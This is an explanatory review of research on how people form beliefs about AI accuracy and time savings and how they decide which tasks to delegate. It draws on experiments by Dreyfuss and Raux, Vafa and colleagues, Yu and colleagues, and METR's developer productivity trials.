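
### Asking for a probability

The simplest method is to ask people for the percentage chance that the AI will succeed, before they see how it does. Experimenters often pay for accuracy so that people have a reason to think about the answer. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, used the binarized scoring rule, which gives people a better chance of a fixed prize the closer their stated probability is to what happens. If someone states a probability *r* that the AI will succeed, she wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² when it succeeds and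 1 − *r*² when it fails. If she believes the AI has a 70% chance of success, then given that belief, stating 70% gives her a 79% chance of the prize, while stating 100% gives her only 70%. She can't do better than to state the number she believes. The scheme is complicated enough that some people try to outwit it, so Dreyfuss and Raux explained it in everyday terms and put the details behind a button.

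Another method is to have people bid to use the AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, offered participants 50 cents whenever an AI tool completed a task, and asked how much they would pay to let it try. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Since the bid decides whether they buy but not what they pay, they have no reason to bid more or less than the attempt is worth to them. Someone who bids 30 cents is acting as if the tool has about a 60% chance of success. Bids are closer to real decisions than estimated percentages are, but they depend on how much a person dislikes gambling.

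Two people can both put the chance that the AI will answer correctly at 60% but differ in how firmly they believe it. To measure this firmness, Biswas and colleagues asked participants what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. A person who would move from 60% to 64% after a right answer, or to 55% after a wrong one, holds her belief about as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, six of them right. If she would move to 73% or 40% instead, she holds it as if she had seen only two. Firmness determines how quickly she will learn, but researchers can infer almost nothing about it from her choices alone.

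### What people infer from one answer

People can't try an AI on every task before deciding what to give it, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this with a "human generalization function", which takes a question, *x*′, and the AI's answer to it, and gives the probability a person then assigns to the AI answering another question, *x*, correctly.

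To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They did not name the model. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, drawn from 79 tasks in two sets of benchmarks that covered subjects such as law, chemistry, logic puzzles and moral reasoning.

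In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. Seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television comedy gives people no reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues wanted more pairs that changed people's minds, so they ran the survey in stages and trained a small language model, BERT, to pick promising pairs for the next stage. They collected 18,972 judgements. Because of this selection, the judgements are good evidence about how people generalise when they do, but they greatly overstate how often people generalise.

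People generalise from an AI's answers in fairly predictable ways. BERT, a language model, could predict from the text of two questions whether a person would change their estimate, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple rule that used only whether the AI had got the earlier question right scored 0.60. Wrong answers also changed people's minds more often than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT's predicted probability of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

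### Why a better model can do worse once people choose the questions

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. A model's score is the sum of *p*(*x*)*t*(*x*) over all questions, where *p*(*x*) is question *x*'s share of the benchmark and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not. In use, people decide which questions to give a model, partly based on what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), question *x*'s share of the questions people give to a particular model *f*. The score becomes the sum of *h*(*x*|*f*)*t*(*x*), which is the model's success rate on the tasks people hand to it.

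This change can reverse the ranking of two models, even when one can do everything the other can and more. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one model can do only arithmetic. A better model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn earlier. A user who tries the weaker model soon sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. When she sees the better model solve a multivariable problem, she concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If she has equal numbers of each, it gets a third of them wrong.

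The general proof requires only one question that the better model gets wrong and one that the weaker model gets right. If people gave the better model only the first question and the weaker model only the second, the better model would score 0% and the weaker one 100%. The proof shows that such a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models, but it doesn't show how often people choose so badly.

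A lower success rate on delegated questions also doesn't always leave the user worse off. Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. With the better model, she gets 200 correct answers. With the weaker one, she gets 100, plus however many of the 200 calculus questions she answers correctly herself. So the better model leaves her worse off only if she would have got more than half of the calculus right, or if a wrong answer is much worse for her than no answer.

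Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar reversal that comes from how much effort people put in rather than which tasks they choose. In their theoretical model, a worker divides limited time among projects she does with an AI. If she judges the AI correctly, a larger AI always raises her total output. If she overrates it, she can withdraw so much effort from each project that, over some range of AI sizes, a larger AI lowers her total output. If she underrates it, her output still rises with the AI's size, but more slowly. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, also argue on theoretical grounds that training a model for the highest overall accuracy generally does not make it most useful to people.

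### Did larger models do worse?

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether people's generalisations suit some models better than others. They took eight models, sampled 500 pairs of questions, and scored how well people's beliefs matched what each model got right. If *b* is the belief that the model will answer correctly, a question it gets right adds *b* to the score, and a question it gets wrong adds *α*(1 − *b*). Here *α* is how much worse it is to use the model when it fails than to leave it unused when it would have succeeded. A person who weighs the two errors this way should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), so the threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. They then divided each score by the highest score possible for that model.

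| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally and worst when mistakes counted most heavily. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored worst in the first case and best in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. In one of their examples, a Llama-2 model correctly tracked players' positions in a football puzzle, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording.

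The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, because nobody had judged most of the sampled pairs. Each score is a fraction of the highest one possible, so it doesn't reflect how many questions a model gets wrong. With *α* at 99, the score mostly measures how much people doubt a model on the questions it would fail. The table therefore shows that people would trust GPT-4 slightly too much on the questions it fails, of which there are fewer. It doesn't show that someone who used GPT-4 would suffer more harm from mistakes than someone who used Alpaca.

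All eight models are also old now, and people have had far more practice with AI since. No one seems to have repeated the survey with current models. The later experiments are narrower, testing which feature of a task people rely on when they generalise.

### Assuming that AI finds hard what people find hard

One respondent in the survey by Vafa and colleagues gave this reason for revising an estimate: "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". The respondent meant easy for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux call this way of thinking human projection and designed several experiments to study it.

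Projection has two parts in their account. People think of an AI as having a general level of ability in a subject, as a pupil does, and they judge how hard each task is for the AI partly by how hard it is for people. Dreyfuss and Raux write this as

perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for the AI,

where *λ* runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for complete projection.

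An invented example shows why people read so much into a mistake on an easy question. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 10%. A teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. If he gets an easy question wrong, she should be 95% sure that he is weak, but only 69% sure if the question was hard. If he instead gets a hard question right, she should be 86% sure that he is strong, but only 55% sure if the question was easy. This reasoning is sound for pupils, but it goes wrong with an AI whose mistakes aren't more common on the questions that pupils find harder.

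Dreyfuss and Raux looked for an AI whose success on a question didn't depend on how hard people found it, and they found one in the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. They collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test, covering fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong. People answered 67% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty.

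Another 911 people each tried ten of these questions, then predicted ChatGPT's success on them. Their average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right. But they gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and about 65% on the hardest, when the true figure was around 80% for both. Their predictions fell by about 3.2 points for every ten-point increase in difficulty. A separate group of 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and their predictions fell by about 6.6 points for the same increase.

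The smaller drop for ChatGPT could mean that people project only partly, or that they project fully but think of ChatGPT as a very good mathematician. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of people who were most optimistic about other people's mathematics. This group's predictions for other people fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, almost the same as the drop for ChatGPT. This suggests that seeing ChatGPT as a strong mathematician explains at least some of the difference.

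If these people had been choosing which questions to delegate, imagined differences between the questions would have misled them. Someone who answers both a hard and an easy question correctly about 75% of the time would wrongly keep the hard one and be too confident in handing over the easy one.

The experiment also measured how people changed their predictions for a hard question after seeing how ChatGPT had done on a different question. Based on the estimated effects, a success on a hard question raised the prediction by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered it by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. Both differences are in the direction that projection predicts, but the difference after failures is much smaller, even though it is the one projection is usually used to explain.

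The same habit works better when people judge each other. In a small comparison on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that after seeing one answer, people predicted another person's next answer better than a language model's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for choices rather than abilities. People expected generative AI to choose as they would, about as strongly as they expected other people to, but their average predictions were substantially more accurate for people.

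Projection is not always a mistake, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call it one. For a user who knows nothing about how an AI works, human difficulty is a reasonable guide when it is related to how often the AI fails. It often is in software, where METR's time horizons rely on models failing more often at tasks that take people longer. The two were unrelated on the school test, but the model tested is now very old. A current model would probably answer nearly all 414 questions correctly, and people who still projected would then mostly err by keeping the hard questions for themselves.

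### Assigning tasks to a person or an AI

Wrong beliefs might do little harm if people corrected them after seeing enough results. Raux (2024) registered an experiment to test this in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, and Dreyfuss and Raux report the findings. Participants assigned each of 60 mathematics questions to a random person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They never answered a question themselves, so their opinion of their own ability could not affect the choice.

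Half the questions were easy for people, who got 78% of them right, and half were hard, with people getting 23% right. The AI got 66% of each kind right. After 60 practice questions, participants made a final decision about whether people or the AI should answer ten more of each kind. The best plan was to give the AI only the hard ones, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI answered everything and 10.1 if people did.

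According to the theory, someone who projects completely can never settle on the best plan. When she sees the AI beat people on hard questions, she concludes that it has more ability and so must beat them on easy ones too. She ends up using it for everything or for nothing. Using it for nothing is always stable, because a person who never uses the AI sees no results that could change her mind. Dreyfuss and Raux also predict that, as an AI improves, people who project will adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

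The experiment varied how the AI appeared. One group saw an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other saw a "black box", which the instructions described without human terms. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to weaken projection.

| | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI both kinds of question | 34% | 15% |
| Gave the AI only the hard questions | 55% | 73% |

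These figures come from a second sample of 117 people. Raux had predicted both differences in the study's registration and planned for 300 to 320 participants. In the first sample, of 309 people, fewer people gave the black box everything, as predicted, but they did not choose the best plan more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many participants had misjudged which questions people found hard. They ran the experiment again with the questions labelled as "grade school" and "high school" level, and this time people did choose the best plan more often. The effect on overuse is therefore fairly well supported, but the improvement in good decisions needs a larger test.

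Even with Morgan, 55% of people found the best plan, which would have been impossible if they had projected completely. Most people evidently learn from 60 results when each one comes with clear feedback and a label for the kind of question. But a third of the Morgan group still gave the AI the easy questions after about 30 chances to see whether they or the AI did better on them, and they got none of the possible gain.

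The way an AI presents itself may affect how well people delegate, though the experiment can't show which detail mattered. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but the difference in overuse stayed about the same after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for this.

### Useless answers that seem stranger

People expect an AI to struggle with what humans find difficult, and they also expect it to misunderstand them in the ways a person might. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this second expectation with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

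The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of equally useless answers to the same request, where one mistake was easier to understand than the other. For instance, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or advice on the best brand of baby food. Other parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand the request in the same way.

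In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read five conversations with a chatbot. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones, which were understandable mistakes for some participants and strange mistakes for others. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones.

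Over the next three weeks, 3.3% and 1.3% of the two groups used the chatbot. That was about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in beliefs.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that parents read too much into the strange mistakes, because Dewey picks answers by a measure of similarity that differs from a person's, and most of its answers are useful. This is plausible, but it depends on strange mistakes being no worse a sign than understandable ones, which a high overall success rate doesn't establish. The experiment does show that two equally useless answers can have quite different effects on whether people come back. A parent who stays away because of one strange answer may keep under-delegating for a long time, since she won't see any more useful answers.

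### Do mistakes on easy tasks put people off more?

If projection guides people's decisions, an AI that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with forks. It made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves.

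People bid less after seeing more mistakes, with average bids of 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the mistakes were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. People bid 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 after mistakes on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance.

This counts against a strong version of the projection account, in which a mistake on an easy task does far more damage than one on a hard task, but it is compatible with a weaker version. Given the margin of error, mistakes on easy diagrams could have lowered bids by up to about three cents more than mistakes on hard ones, or by the same amount. The study therefore can't exclude a difference as large as the effect of two extra mistakes, which lowered bids by two or three cents. Anthis and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to reliably detect a difference of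 five cents.

The two sets of experiments also gave people different amounts of information. In Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment, participants saw one result and had to guess the rest, which is when a general idea of ability is most useful. Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten results, arranged roughly in order of difficulty, followed by a summary. These participants could see where the AI failed, so they had little need for a general idea of its ability. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of mistakes as long as they can see it clearly, and propose testing this with patterns that are harder to spot.

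An average bid is also a poor test of whether people learned the pattern. Someone who sees a tool fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Since participants bid on both kinds, these changes could cancel out in the average. A better measure of delegation judgement is how much bids differed between diagrams the tool could draw and diagrams it couldn't.

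Other measures in the study did move in the direction that projection predicts. People who had seen mistakes on easy diagrams ended with a slightly lower opinion of how useful AI was to them in general. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five mistakes on easy diagrams bid reliably less than those who had seen five on hard ones. The second result held after a correction for the number of tests, but it came from an unplanned search through many comparisons and needs to be replicated. It may arise because people who know little about AI rely most on what they know about people.

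Together with the mathematics experiments, the null result suggests that projection strongly shapes what people expect of an AI before they have much evidence, but has less influence on what they do once they have seen a clear record of its performance. Most people who use AI at work are somewhere in between. They have seen many answers, but on a mix of tasks, in no particular order, and often without finding out which were right.

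### Beliefs that carry over from one task to the next

People who use one assistant for many purposes can also carry an impression of it from one kind of task to another. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people complete a total of 7,200 trials across three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI. The AI was scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. In each trial participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, which Biswas and colleagues count as accepting its output. They then saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to be right next time.

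A person who ended one task believing the AI's accuracy was ten points higher than someone else did began the next with a belief three to four points higher. Some of this could be because some people give high numbers to everything. Stronger evidence comes from the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task, which also predicted people's starting beliefs in the next, as long as the analysis left out the beliefs they had stated in the previous task. Because the order of tasks was random, this suggests that good or bad experience with one task changed expectations of the next.

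Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. Real AI systems that are better at one kind of work tend to be better at others, so someone who has watched an assistant fail repeatedly has some reason to expect less of it elsewhere. Carry-over is most misleading when an AI's abilities are very uneven, as they were in this experiment. A person who has just seen the AI answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly will start the grammar task expecting too much.

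The carry-over seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers didn't change what people expected on other questions. But their respondents saw a single answer from an unnamed model, while these participants spent ten trials with one assistant. A run of good or bad answers may create a general impression that one answer doesn't.

Such an impression wears off slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. If *m* is the current belief and *n* measures how firmly the person held her initial belief, the correct change after the *t*th answer is

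(*f* − *m*)/(*n* + *t*),

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They worked out *n* from the hypothetical questions described earlier. Participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as they should have. That estimate uses only the 3,430 changes for which people's answers to the hypothetical questions passed the strictest checks. Looser checks, which kept up to 6,560 changes, gave estimates of 0.47 to 0.49.

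Suppose someone starts the grammar task believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. The AI then gets three out of ten right. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate would fall to 50%. If she updated half as much, it would fall to about 60%, which is twice the true figure of 30%. Slow updating accounts for only a third of her remaining error. The rest comes from her firm but wrong starting belief, which ten answers are too few to correct.

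These beliefs and people's self-confidence both affected what they handed over, as they should when people compare themselves with the AI. When Biswas and colleagues considered the two together, a belief about the AI that was ten points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and self-confidence that was ten points higher lowered them by about 14%. The two effects are not very different in size and their margins of error overlap, although Biswas and colleagues call beliefs about the AI the main driver of delegation.

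People also differed before they had seen any answers. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial belief that was roughly eight points higher. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about AI knowledge also started out more optimistic, even though the AI was scripted to be wrong most of the time at grammar. Knowing more about AI in general did not help them predict how this one would do at a particular task, so a test of delegation judgement can't replace questions about the tasks themselves with a general AI knowledge questionnaire.

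## How people judge the time AI will save

To apply Mollick's rule, someone who delegates to save time has to predict how long the task would take her with the AI and by hand, as well as whether the AI will succeed. Researchers can test the time predictions by collecting them before timing people who do the tasks each way.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the time people expected AI to save on very simple tasks with the time it actually saved, in three studies with 2,691 participants. METR made the same comparison for professional software work. Both found that people expected AI to save far more time than it did.

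### Simple tasks in a chat window

Yu and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of tasks, each with an easy and a harder version. For example, people had to name one Olympic medallist or five, add two numbers or seven, and review a water bottle in one sentence or five. Even the harder versions took less than five minutes without AI.

In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each. A chatbot running GPT-4o appeared below the answer box, and using it was optional. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent at least one prompt as having used AI. They compared this use with the preferences of a separate sample, who read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI.

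| Tasks | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 47% |
| Easy versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |

Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who did that task used it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. The evidence is indirect, because participants reported what they would prefer, not what they would do. Someone may prefer to do a sum herself and still try the chatbot when it is right below the answer box. Some participants prompted it only out of curiosity, or to check an answer they already had. Still, the gap between stated preferences and actual use suggests that surveys of what people would delegate poorly predict how often they will turn to AI.

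The second study measured time. A sample of 600 people predicted how long each task would take them alone and with help, from AI for some participants and from another person for others. A separate sample of 1,001 people did the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or to prompt the chatbot at least once, and excluded wrong and careless answers.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
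|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, all tasks | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual, all tasks | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
| Actual, easy versions | 60.2 s | 70.2 s | −10.0 s |

People predicted fairly accurately how long they would take alone. Nearly all of the error came from the time with AI, which was twice what they had predicted. The actual saving was so small that it could be due to chance. AI made people ten seconds slower on the easy versions, so it must have saved them roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones.

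Errors this large would badly distort the threshold given by Mollick's rule. With the predicted times, the AI is worth trying if its chance of success is above 43.3/99, or 44%. With the actual times, the threshold is 86.2/93.7, or 92%. Someone who trusted the predictions would use an AI that succeeded half the time and lose time by doing so.

Yu and colleagues divide the time with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and reading it. Prompting took 48.7 seconds, more than people had predicted for the whole task, and dealing with the answer took 37.6 seconds. They give no separate figure for waiting, but these two add up to the full 86 seconds, so one of them presumably includes it. In 41% of cases people copied the instructions into the chat, which took them 66 seconds on average for the whole task, compared with 102 for those who wrote their own prompt.

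The ten-second loss therefore depends heavily on the tool. An AI built into a word processor has access to the text, so a person who wants it to find a spelling mistake has less to type or copy. A newer model in the same chat window would reduce the loss much less, because GPT-4o can already add 27 and 56.

People's optimism was also specific to AI. When the help came from another participant, described as highly intelligent, they expected their time to fall only from 94 seconds to 83.

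The results for effort are more favourable to AI. Participants rated their effort from 1 to 7 on a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. The average was 2.36 for those who worked alone and 1.74 for those who worked with AI. AI did make the tasks feel easier, though the difference of 0.62 is smaller than the 0.90 people had predicted. Yu and colleagues call the use of AI on such tasks inefficient, which seems too strong, because a person who would happily take ten extra seconds to think less is choosing well by her own standard.

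In the first study, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 compared with 1.99). But they had chosen to use it, perhaps because they found the task hard, so the second study, which assigned people at random, gives the better comparison.

### Whether people used AI on the right tasks

People can overestimate the average saving and still know which tasks AI speeds up. In the second study, AI clearly sped up six of the 24 tasks and clearly slowed down five. It saved 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review and 81 on rewriting a long passage, but added 35 seconds when people had to name the colour that white and black make. If people had used AI only on the six tasks it sped up, they would have saved about 13 seconds per task, averaged over all 24, which is nearly twice what they saved by using it on everything. The true figure is probably a little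 lower, because some of the largest savings will be partly due to chance.

People in the first study had some sense of the difference, since they used AI on 57% of the harder versions and 38% of the easy ones. If we assume that every harder version is better done with AI and every easy one without it, the hit rate is 57% and the false-alarm rate is 38%, which gives a rough *d′* of about 0.5. The stated preferences, 46% for the harder versions and 20% for the easy ones, give a *d′* of about 0.7. So people seem to have distinguished between the tasks slightly better when they only had to say what they would do than when they had the chatbot available.

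This calculation pools everyone's choices, and at least two of the harder tasks took longer with AI. Part of the drop may also come from the 17.5% of participants who used AI for all four of their tasks. When Yu and colleagues excluded them and the 20.7% who never used AI, the gap between stated and actual use was no longer reliably larger on easy tasks.

A more basic limit is that one group of people made the predictions and another did the tasks, apart from 307 people who took part in both samples of the second study. Yu and colleagues designed the studies this way because predicting a time or stating a preference might change how someone then behaves. But it means they can't tell whether the people who expect the largest savings are the ones who use AI when they shouldn't. They also did not control how much participants stood to gain by working quickly, and someone with a deadline might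 choose more carefully.

### How using AI once leads to using it again

People might learn to predict the savings better as they use AI more. In the third study, 592 people began by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could use the chatbot if they wanted.

People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started alone did not clearly differ in their later AI use from those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the gap seems to arise because using AI encourages people to use it again. People who chose AI for the later tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who did not.

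Yu and colleagues argue that using AI made people worse at judging time. Participants generally agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but those who had started with AI agreed less strongly, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But they answered after the last task, when more of those who had started with AI had just chosen to use it again, so some may have been justifying that choice. Habit could also explain the increase in use without any change in beliefs. One participant said they used the chatbot because they were already using it. Because the later tasks followed immediately, the study can't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

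Doing two tasks with AI did not correct people's predictions, which isn't surprising. Someone who does a sum with a chatbot in 70 seconds never finds out that she could have done it alone in 60. People who use AI at work every day rarely find out how long a task would have taken without it, since they seldom do the same task both ways.

### Experienced developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial with people who had plenty of experience in their work. The 16 software developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks that needed doing and completed 246 of them during the trial, taking an average of two hours each. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers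 then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it.

When developers were allowed to use AI, they could choose any tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this is like expecting to finish in 76 minutes, taking 119, and believing afterwards that it took 80. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

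Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who could tell when it was slowing her down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore think that overoptimism led developers to use AI too much. Developers may instead have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said working with AI took less effort, 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, and METR paid them $150 an hour, so working slowly didn't reduce their pay. This could explain why they kept using AI, but not why they thought it made them faster.

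Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one developer spent at least an hour on an AI attempt before discarding it and doing the task by hand. As in the chat window, much of the extra time went to work that exists only because of the AI, which people may forget to include in a forecast.

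The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI, because it was measured in early 2025 among developers who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that the slowdown was larger on the tasks developers were most familiar with, and they warn against applying the figure to other settings. The finding about judgement is likely to hold for longer. Skilled people misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even after weeks of using it on their own work.

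### The tasks developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable, mainly because, as AI improved, more and more developers did not want to work without it.

The second trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for the returning and new developers.

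| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean AI saved time. Both estimates from the second trial suggest a saving, but both intervals also include a slowdown.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

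A developer who leaves a task off her list has decided that AI should do it, and she won't accept a random assignment that might make her do it without AI. The trial therefore misses the tasks she was most certain about handing over. It doesn't miss the tasks she thinks AI is bad at in the same way, because a developer who is allowed to use AI can always decide not to.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her 100 minutes by hand. With AI, five of them would take 95 minutes each and the other five 40 minutes each. AI would cut her total time from 1,000 minutes to 675, a saving of 32.5%. If she leaves the five tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

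The example assumes she knows which five those are. If she held back tasks at random, or because of mistaken beliefs about the AI, the saving measured on the remaining tasks would be roughly right. METR knows that developers expected AI to help a great deal with the missing tasks, but the first trial gives good reason to doubt such expectations. So METR can't tell how far off its estimate is without knowing how well developers judge which tasks to delegate.

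The missing tasks would also make it hard to score that judgement. Without the easiest decisions, developers would appear worse at telling tasks apart than they are. Work records at least show how the AI did on the tasks people handed over, but the trial has no times, with or without AI, for the tasks developers held back.

Some developers also affected the data after the coin flip, because they were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks. This had been a minor problem in the first trial, where developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything had a similar slowdown of 21%.

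Timing the work had also become harder because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Others said they now took on different tasks, ones that suited AI. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in a separate survey how much AI had increased the value of their work, rather than its speed.

### Could developers tell where AI would help?

In the first trial, developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But this doesn't show that they could predict whether AI would shorten a task.

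A better test compares AI's effect across tasks with different forecast savings. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving increased, and it disappeared on the third of tasks where developers expected AI to save the most, at least 33% of their time. So developers could partly tell which tasks AI would help with more, even though their forecasts were poorly calibrated. On these results, a developer who used AI only where she expected to save a third of her time or more would on average have avoided the slowdown. Becker and colleagues advise caution about all such comparisons because the trial was too small to divide up reliably.

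A blogger ran a similar test on the data METR published from the second trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

This again suggests that developers can partly tell where AI will help, but the difference could easily be due to chance. TFD gives no margins of error, but as a rule of thumb, the margin for a difference between two halves of a sample is about twice the margin for the whole sample. METR's interval for the new developers extends about 12 points in each direction, so the margin on TFD's seven-point difference is probably around 20 points. TFD also tried other cut-offs and chose one hour because it produced a larger difference. Choosing a cut-off this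 way tends to exaggerate the result.

The cut-off is also a problem because it is in minutes. If a developer expects AI to cut a 90-minute task to 35 minutes, TFD counts the 61% saving as small. If she expects AI to cut a ten-hour task to nine hours, TFD counts the 10% saving as large. The 12% could therefore reflect something about long tasks instead of developers' judgement. The first trial's analysis is a better test because it used percentages.

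The missing tasks have the opposite effect. If developers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most, the true difference between high and low forecasts is larger than the one TFD measured. TFD tried to adjust for this by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it did in the most favourable cases in the data. This gave an overall time saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large saving and does not present the figure as a best guess.

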